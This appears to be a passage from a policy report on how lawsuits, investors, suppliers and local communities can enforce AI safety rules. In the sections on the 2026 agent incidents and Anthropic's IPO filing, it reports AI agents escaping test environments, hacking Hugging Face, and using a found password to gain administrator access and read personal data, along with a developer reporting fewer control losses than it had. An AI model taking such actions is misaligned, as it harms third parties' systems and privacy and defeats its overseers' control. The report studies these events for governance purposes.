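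Most viable claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). For example, if claimants have a 20% chance of winning $100 million and a trial would cost each side $5 million, the claimants expect to gain $15 million from a trial and the developer expects to lose $25 million. Any settlement between those figures is better for both sides than a trial. A developer that fears having to hand over internal documents in discovery will pay more, perhaps on condition that the documents stay secret, which prevents regulators from learning from them.

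If the case reaches judgment, the court can award compensation, add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and order the developer to change its practices. Such an order could hurt the developer more than the damages. For example, a developer that has to stop testing agents for three months may fall behind its competitors.

### What a claimant must prove

American law offers three main routes.

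| Standard | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Courts have barely begun to decide what reasonable care means for an AI model |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | A court may decide that a chatbot is not a product |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm, however careful the developer was | Courts rarely add to the list of such activities |

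Van der Merwe and colleagues gave an example of negligence that resembles the events of 2026. Researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable if it had not taken reasonable precautions.

A safety rule helps define reasonable care. If a company breaks a law meant to prevent a particular harm, and that harm follows, courts often treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence that the company must rebut. In principle, a victim could therefore use a breach of SB 53 to support a negligence claim, even though only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties.

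If a developer breaks its own published policy, such as the framework SB 53 requires, the people it harmed can cite the breach in court. Judges usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard, but the risk still gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law has a gap. When a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he should have been driving such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, thinks courts are unlikely to do this if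 they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has assessed a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Courts have not settled whether these rules cover chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead on the basis that its app was a product. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI is now arguing in another Florida case that ChatGPT is not a product. In the European Union, a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim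 compensation for defective commercial AI software.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment so far was for copyright infringement and was unrelated to safety. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on pirated copies of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that copyright law permitted the training as fair use, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, three months before a trial on damages was due to begin.

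Another judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in July 2026. She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they wanted to about $101 million, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026)).

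American copyright law gave the authors who sued Anthropic an advantage that victims of an unsafe model may lack. Owners can win up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement without proving how much money they lost. For 482,000 books, the maximum comes to about $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to settle even if it thought such an award unlikely.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, but it can still train on books it buys. The payment equaled more than three months of revenue at the company's run rate of about $5 billion when it settled, but only about eight days of revenue at its July 2026 run rate of $65 billion.

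### Chatbots and suicide

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the chatbot, whose terms of service forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

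Thubron writes that, because of the suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though it relaxed other mental-health restrictions a month later. The company also introduced parental controls. In May 2026 it added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*. Some of these features work only for adults who have opted in.

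More families have sued since. One case concerns the death of a 40-year-old man from Colorado (CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). A Lebanese couple whose 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026 want damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). A court order imposing those limits would work much like a safety rule. California's courts have grouped many of the suits into a single proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)).

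Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a bigger change after Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Federal regulators and senators were pressing Character.AI at the same time, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the ban.

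Some newer suits blame ChatGPT for helping a user to harm others. In September 2026, survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 suits against OpenAI (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). Victims of a shooting at Florida State University have also sued. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These cases matter for safety rules on catastrophic misuse because both raise the question of when a developer is liable for a crime that someone else committed with its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the answer to vary by state, as it has for gun manufacturers.

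### Suits over the 2026 agent incidents

Hugging Face has the clearest legal claim over the July break-in, but it worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach and is not a party to the first lawsuit over it (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). Companies in the same industry often have business reasons to stay on good terms.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead on September 29. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. LASST says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can give an organisation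 grounds to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. But OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", may reply that educating people about AI safety is LASST's normal work.

Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). LASST still has to prove its case, and the computer crime law covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission. OpenAI told its agents to hack during a test, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI knowingly caused them to enter Hugging Face.

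Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community, rather than claiming penalties under SB 53. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. (Losing control of an agent does not always mean that it attacked anyone.)

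Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But judges can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over medical implants, counting each misleading communication with doctors or patients as a violation.

A court order might matter more. Bonta alleges that another agent escaped during training on September 20, and that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). A judge could require such runs to stop automatically.

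Neither suit directly caused the changes OpenAI has announced so far, such as more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. The company described them in August, before either suit was filed, though it may have expected lawsuits. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims by mid-November.

### Harm larger than a company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages loses its force for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

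0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion,

but the developer's expected liability is only

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million.

A $1 billion precaution that removes the risk would be well worth taking for society, which would gain $5 billion. The developer would save only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. It would need $1 trillion in assets for its savings to match the precaution's cost.

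Weil's answer is to make developers pay punitive damages for near misses, when a model does limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic. In the example, if near misses are 100 times as common as the catastrophe, the developer has a 10% chance of causing a near miss. If a court charged $50 billion for a near miss, the developer's expected cost would be $5 billion, equal to the expected harm. If near misses were only ten times as common as the catastrophe, the court would have to charge $500 billion, which the developer could not pay. With these numbers, the developer could pay the full charge only if near misses were at least 50 times as common as the catastrophe.

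American constitutional law is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. If a break-in did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would probably have to stay below $100 million. Courts would also need a credible estimate of how bad a near miss could have been, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

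### What tobacco litigation produced, and when

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for about 40 years the companies paid them nothing. In 1988 a jury made the first award against a cigarette maker, giving $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and her family dropped the lawsuit in 1992, nine years after she filed it.

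The case had still made some of the companies' internal documents public. In 1994 the press and researchers received thousands more pages, which a paralegal had secretly copied at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. The documents showed that executives had privately accepted for decades that nicotine was addictive. That year Mississippi and Minnesota sued the industry to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Minnesota's lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages in discovery.

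In 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters and to publish their documents online. The federal government used those documents in its own lawsuit, and in 2006 a judge found that the companies had deceived the public. Congress cited her findings in 2009, when it gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco.

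The suits gave governments evidence and money, but the settlement came 44 years after the first case and the federal law 55 years after it. Private claimants achieved little until states joined in and an insider leaked documents.

Because the settlement payments depend on cigarette sales, they gave states a stake in the industry's survival. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 states supported lowering the bond. Most states spent little of the settlement money on preventing smoking.

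AI cases may move faster because states joined within months of the break-in. But California also has a financial interest in AI investment, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Who should be able to sue?

Supporters of wider liability argue that courts can respond to new dangers before a regulator has written a rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company would find it harder to win over judges in many states than to win over a single agency. They also note that companies pay damages on top of any fine for breaking a safety rule. But if governments must choose between liability and regulation, they prefer regulation, because lawsuits are slow and victims may never discover which model harmed them.

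Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks broad liability could stifle innovation. He notes that Congress or regulators shielded Covid vaccines and rocket launches from many claims, and describes damages as a "casino" in which a few lucky claimants win large sums. He suggests immunity for developers that follow industry best practices, or contracts that divide the risk between developers and their customers. Weil objects that the best practices may not be good enough, since nobody yet knows how to make these models safe. Contracts also do little for third parties, though Ball would have them provide some compensation. A company that an AI agent attacks, for example, may never have dealt with the developer. Ball and Weil are closer on catastrophes, because Ball thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs, so that liability alone barely affects them.

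Legislators have mostly left a private right to sue out of their safety laws, so ordinary people can't sue over a violation of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, but only the state can act if a developer fails to publish its framework or report an incident and nobody can show an injury.

Laws can be enforced sooner when individuals have the right to sue, as Illinois and Texas show. Both states passed laws against collecting people's fingerprints or face scans without consent. Illinois lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and its residents won a $650 million settlement from Facebook, which shut down its face-recognition system in 2021. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue. The state took more than a decade to bring its first case, although it then obtained $1.4 billion from the same company.

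The Illinois law also shows why legislators hesitate. In 2023 the state's highest court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its own employees $17 billion. The legislature limited damages the following year.

A narrower right might avoid this. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens can sue polluters, but they must first give 60 days' notice and cannot proceed if the government is already pursuing the case. Penalties go to the Treasury rather than to the claimants. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens cannot sue under the act over violations wholly in the past, so a company that fixes the problem in time usually avoids the suit. A similar right under SB 53 would give a developer 60 days to publish a missing framework or file a late report, and a reason to do so. It would not help with a single break-in that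 was over before anyone could give notice.

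## Investors and suppliers: withholding money, chips, computing and distribution

An investor can withhold new money within days, and a cloud company can cut off computing within hours, without having to prove that anyone was harmed. A lawsuit can take years to cost a developer anything. Developers need enormous amounts of both money and computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

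### Selling, voting and refusing new money

When a shareholder sells, somebody else buys the shares and the company loses no cash. Selling hurts the company only if enough shareholders sell to keep the price low. The company would then raise less money from new shares, and staff would value their share-based pay less.

Shareholders can use their votes to try to change a company's directors or policies while keeping their shares. Investors can also decline to buy newly issued shares or renew a loan, which directly leaves the company with less to spend.

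Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared voting with "exit", meaning selling shares or boycotting products. In their model, companies harm outsiders and some investors care about those outsiders. Voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly, while exit does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

Voting works well in the model because each shareholder pays only a small part of the cost of doing the right thing. In a simplified version, a shareholder votes for a safety measure when

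λ · (h − c) > s · c,

where h is the harm the measure prevents, c is its cost to the company, s is the fraction of the company she owns, and λ is how much she values a dollar of benefit to others compared with a dollar of her own.

Suppose the measure costs the company $400 million and prevents $1 billion of harm, for a net gain to society of $600 million. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $400, so she would vote for the measure even if she valued a dollar of benefit to others at a ten-thousandth of a cent. A founder who owns 10% would lose $40 million, so he would vote for it only if he valued a dollar of benefit to others at about seven cents or more.

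If the small shareholder sells her shares instead, an investor who cares less can buy them at a slightly lower price, and the company carries on. In an earlier model by Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), investors who refused to hold polluters' shares had to control more than 20% of the market's money before any polluter reformed.

Broccardo and colleagues add that exit works better than voting if most investors are purely selfish, because the few who care would lose every vote. But in the working-paper version, they also found that exit can produce a worse result than if everyone had been selfish, because people's private reasons for joining an exit do not match society's interests.

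### South Africa and ExxonMobil

In the 1980s many American universities, cities and pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa, to put pressure on its apartheid government. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that this pressure, and companies' decisions to leave the country, had little discernible effect on the companies' share prices or on South African financial markets. The campaign may still have had a political effect by helping to persuade Congress to impose sanctions in 1986.

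Lenders had a much more visible effect. At the end of July 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. This caused a crisis in which the rand fell sharply and, by early September, the government had suspended repayment of about $14 billion of foreign debt. Chase described its decision as a response to financial risk, though campaigners had been pressing American banks for years. The banks mostly wanted their money back, and in 1986 they agreed to a new repayment schedule without requiring an end to apartheid.

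In the best-known shareholder vote of recent years, a new investment fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the 12 seats on ExxonMobil's board in May 2021. The fund owned only about 0.02% of the company, but it succeeded because the largest fund managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, backed some of its candidates. Engine No. 1 had argued that Exxon was unprepared for a shift away from oil and was a poor investment. Exxon had lost about $22 billion in 2020, so shareholders had a financial reason to vote for change even if they didn't care about the climate.

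Exxon remained committed to oil after the new directors joined its board. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investors who had proposed a resolution on its emissions, and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. Shareholders who replace directors still have to rely on the new ones to carry out the policy the shareholders wanted.

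### Who can outvote an AI developer's leaders?

Engine No. 1 could not have won at Anthropic, where the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but thezvi notes that they receive non-voting shares. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

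This protects Anthropic's leaders both from shareholders who want them to ignore safety and from those who want them to do more about it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Public shareholders don't have enough votes to hold him to that promise.

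OpenAI has a different structure, which governments helped to shape. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, and part of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on it doing so by a deadline. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring in court, and they obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. SoftBank's deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to reach an agreement with the two states, although SoftBank did not ask for the commitment.

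At listed technology companies, shareholders have proposed several resolutions on AI. They mostly asked for reports and would not have bound the board.

| Company | Date | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple | February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | About 37% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
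| Netflix | June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | About 43% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |

None of these resolutions passed. But the low figures at Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders, because both companies' founders control most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he voted against the resolution and everyone else voted, it won about 44% of the remaining votes.

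These votes are only indirect evidence about safety rules. A shareholder who wants a report on misinformation may not want to delay a model, which would cost far more. Shareholders also risk little by supporting a resolution that will probably fail.

Shareholders may have more influence over the developers' suppliers than over the developers themselves. No founder controls most of the votes at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, so a successful shareholder campaign could require one of them to sell only to developers that obey the law. As with Boise Cascade, pressuring a company's business partners may work better than pressuring the company itself.

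### How badly do developers need new money?

OpenAI is the more vulnerable of the two large independent developers. In September 2026 it was trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI's operating loss was around $13.5 billion in one quarter. At that rate, $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses, though some of those losses may not be cash spending.

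The lower valuation also costs existing shareholders money. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 1.6% of the company instead of about 1.43%, a difference worth roughly $2.1 billion. That is more than five times the $400 million cost of complying in the earlier example. Investors could make a developer obey a safety rule if they cut its valuation by as much for breaking the rule and restored it when the company complied. But these investors were worried about the price and OpenAI's losses rather than safety.

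Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share offering then added about $79 billion. Only $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within 12 months, so new investors have little leverage over it for now. Investors probably had the most influence just before the offering, when they could have demanded a safety condition in return for buying shares.

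Developers may need lenders for longer. Some companies already borrow at an interest rate that rises if they miss an environmental target, and lenders could tie rates to compliance with a safety rule in the same way. If the rate on a $10 billion loan rose by a quarter of a percentage point until the developer filed a missing report, the delay would cost the developer $25 million a year. That wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a profitable model, but it is 25 times the largest penalty for a violation of SB 53.

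### The share offerings and what they disclosed

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares began trading on November 19 and opened at $111.50.

Anthropic's IPO filing warned investors about the risks, devoting 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also contains details that matter to regulators, including that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft. Four Anthropic models had also reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a testing environment was wrongly connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to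 another organisation's system, changed its settings and accessed somebody's personal data (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).

NDTV describes these test failures as previously undisclosed, though they may overlap with the three break-ins that Anthropic announced in the summer. American law lets investors sue over a prospectus that omits important facts, so a share offering can lead a developer to publish information that a safety rule doesn't require. Regulators can then read that information for free.

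The successful offering also casts some doubt on the claim that investors won't tolerate delay. Anthropic warned that pausing training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but investors who knew about the pause still paid more than the company first asked. The evidence is limited because a pause to protect valuable software from thieves also protects investors' money. Investors might have reacted differently if Anthropic had delayed a finished model to reduce a risk to the public.

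Other evidence suggests that falling behind can be very costly. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in two Chinese competitors fell between July 15 and 17, Zhipu AI's by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%. Taboga cautions that other news affected markets that week, so the new model may not have caused the whole fall. Still, a listed developer that expects such losses has another reason to resist a rule that slows it down. In the decision rule, the losses it expects from investors' reactions would raise C, the cost of complying.

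In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier, and says the returns on its safety spending are unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). But it also warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could lead to a public backlash and regulation that hurt Anthropic (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A pension fund with shares across the industry could lose money on all of them after one company's accident, so it has a financial reason to want every developer to obey the same rules.

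OpenAI has not yet gone public. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety concerns (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). These concerns may therefore have delayed its access to a large source of money. But in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was reportedly already considering a delay until 2027 to seek a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, and by then its lawyers will have to decide how to describe the more than 80 losses of control that it reported to California's Attorney General.

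### Chips, computing and distribution

Chip makers, cloud companies and app stores look like strong gatekeepers because developers have few alternatives to them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design. Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

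| Supplier | What it can withhold | When the developer feels it | What the supplier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New chips | After months or years | Who bought its chips, and how many |
| Cloud companies | Computing already in use | Within hours | How much computing a customer uses |
| App stores | New downloads and updates | Within days or weeks | How the app behaves |
| Card networks | Card payments | Within days | Payments and complaints |

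Refusing to sell chips is the least precise of these measures. The developer keeps the chips it already has, and TSMC mostly deals with chip designers rather than developers. If TSMC stopped making one of Nvidia's chips, it would hurt hundreds of customers that had broken no rule. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make the general point in *Mapping AI Policy* that government intervention becomes less precise the further up the supply chain it occurs.

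Cloud companies are better placed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for them as intermediaries between the government and AI developers. The companies would secure models against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and enforce the rules by restricting or cutting off customers that break them.

Some verification needs only the information on a bill. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53, in

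10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The cloud company could tell the state that this customer may have trained a model covered by the law, without reading any of its data.

A cloud company can't tell from a customer's bill whether the customer was training one large model, training several small ones or answering users' requests. A developer could also divide the work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. Even a cloud company that knew how much computing a developer had used couldn't tell from that whether the developer had tested the model or hidden an incident. It would need a regulator or an auditor to tell it about most violations of safety rules.

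Cloud companies and app stores have cut off customers before. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler from their app stores because it had failed to control violent posts. Amazon then stopped hosting it, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. Apple let the app return that spring after Parler improved its moderation. However, Parler was easy to remove because it was small, and Amazon had little to lose by dropping it.

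### The demands to remove Grok

Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of posts that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On January 9, 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the problem was fixed. A group of 28 campaign organisations made a similar demand the following week.

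Neither Apple nor Google publicly removed the apps from its store, though both seemed well placed to do so. Both stores have rules against the kind of images Grok was producing, anyone could see the violation, and the apps could have returned once Grok stopped. Outsiders don't know what the two companies may have demanded in private.

Governments acted more openly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Britain's communications regulator and California's Attorney General opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying users. On January 14 it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia in February, after X promised further safeguards. The threat of removal from the app stores may have contributed to X's concessions, but the blocks are the clearer example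 of a penalty that ended when the developer made them.

Apple and Google also had reasons to hesitate before removing Grok. Its developer, xAI, was already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, and Google makes Gemini, which competes directly with Grok. If either had removed Grok, xAI could have claimed that safety was an excuse to weaken a rival. Removal would also have left Grok available on the web and on phones where people had already installed it.

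### The card networks and Pornhub

Visa and Mastercard moved much faster against Pornhub, a pornography site where anyone could upload videos. On December 4, 2020, a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. Four days later Pornhub banned uploads by unverified users. On December 10 both card networks stopped processing its payments, and within four days Pornhub had removed roughly 10 million videos, most of those on the site, because unverified users had uploaded them.

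Pornhub depended on two card networks with few substitutes, and both cut it off on the same day. They lost little by doing so because Pornhub was only a tiny part of their business, and continuing to serve it could have harmed their reputations and exposed them to lawsuits. Pornhub changed its policy even though it still earned money from advertising.

It is less clear that the threat was conditional. Visa later allowed payments at some of the parent company's other sites, but neither network restored ordinary payments at Pornhub, even after it had deleted the videos. The company may have deleted them in the hope of regaining card payments, or because it feared prosecutors and advertisers more than the card networks. The ban also hurt performers who had verified their identities and broken no rules, because they could no longer sell videos to customers who paid by card.

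Card networks would have less power over AI developers, whose large business customers can pay by bank transfer. Such a ban would affect OpenAI's nearly 100 million paying subscribers more. But card networks would probably wait for a regulator to identify a violation, because an inadequate test for biological weapons risk is far harder for them to recognise than child abuse images.

### Suppliers with a stake in the developer

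The cloud companies and chip makers have much more to lose from cutting off an AI developer than Visa did. When Anthropic sold shares in November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion worth in a separate sale. All six supply Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through other companies. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

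These stakes weaken the main reason for using gatekeepers, which is that they gain little from a violation. Suppose Anthropic's share price would fall by 5% if Amazon cut off its computing. Amazon's stake of more than $100 billion would lose over $5 billion. If the chance of discovery were 10%, as in the earlier auditor example, Amazon would have a financial reason to cut Anthropic off only if the penalty for not doing so were more than $50 billion.

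A supplier that cut off a developer would also lose large fees. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. It will also pay SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). The developer could also sue the supplier unless their contract allowed the suspension.

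Competition could instead make suppliers too harsh. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies with their own models may favour those models over Claude in pricing, placement or access to computing (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). SpaceXAI might benefit if Claude became unavailable for a month, whether or not Anthropic had broken a rule. A supplier's decision could therefore depend on whether it earns more from the developer as a customer than it loses to it as a rival.

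A legislature could reduce both problems by having a regulator, rather than the supplier, judge whether a developer had broken a rule. If the developer had, every cloud company would have to stop selling it computing for new training until the regulator confirmed that the developer had complied. Models already in use would keep running, so hospitals and banks would not lose their tools. The suspension would not strictly be a direct cost, because a regulator would order it, but it would still use the developer's dependence on its suppliers. It would work less well against Google, which would have to cut off its own researchers, so the regulator would need to inspect Google's data centres itself.

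## Local communities and campaign groups: delaying construction and protesting

Even a developer with plenty of money and chips needs a data centre, which takes land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Local residents can contest all three, and unlike the cloud companies, most residents lose little if the project fails.

### How residents stop a project

The quickest way for communities to delay construction is through zoning, the local rules on what owners may build on their land. In February 2026, more than 300 people in New Brunswick, New Jersey, came to a council meeting in a room that holds 80 to oppose a small data centre. The council voted unanimously to ban data centres from the site, less than two weeks after the plan became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

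Residents can also challenge a permit in court. In California, a judge halted a million-square-foot complex because county officials had violated the state's environmental review law, according to *Another One Bites The Dust* in The Brockovich Report, a campaigner's newsletter. At utility hearings, residents can ask regulators to make data centres pay for the power lines they need. Such a charge makes a project more expensive without stopping it.

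On November 3, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many of these apply only to data centres above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or for a fixed period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centres may become more valuable because new ones will be harder to build. A developer that has already secured the computing power it needs could therefore benefit if the limits hold back its rivals.

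### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $7 billion pays for chips. The owner pays 10% a year for its money, and the chips lose 20% of their original price each year as better ones come out. If a dispute keeps the finished building idle for six months, the owner loses

- $10 billion × 10% × ½ = $500 million in financing costs;
- $7 billion × 20% × ½ = $700 million in the value of the chips.

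The total is $1.2 billion, three times the $400 million cost of complying with a safety rule in the earlier example. It excludes any losses from customers who switch to competitors in the meantime.

But most disputes start before the chips arrive. If the owner has spent only $500 million on land, design and deposits, a six-month delay costs it $25 million in financing. The owner can also put the chips in another building, if it can find one with power.

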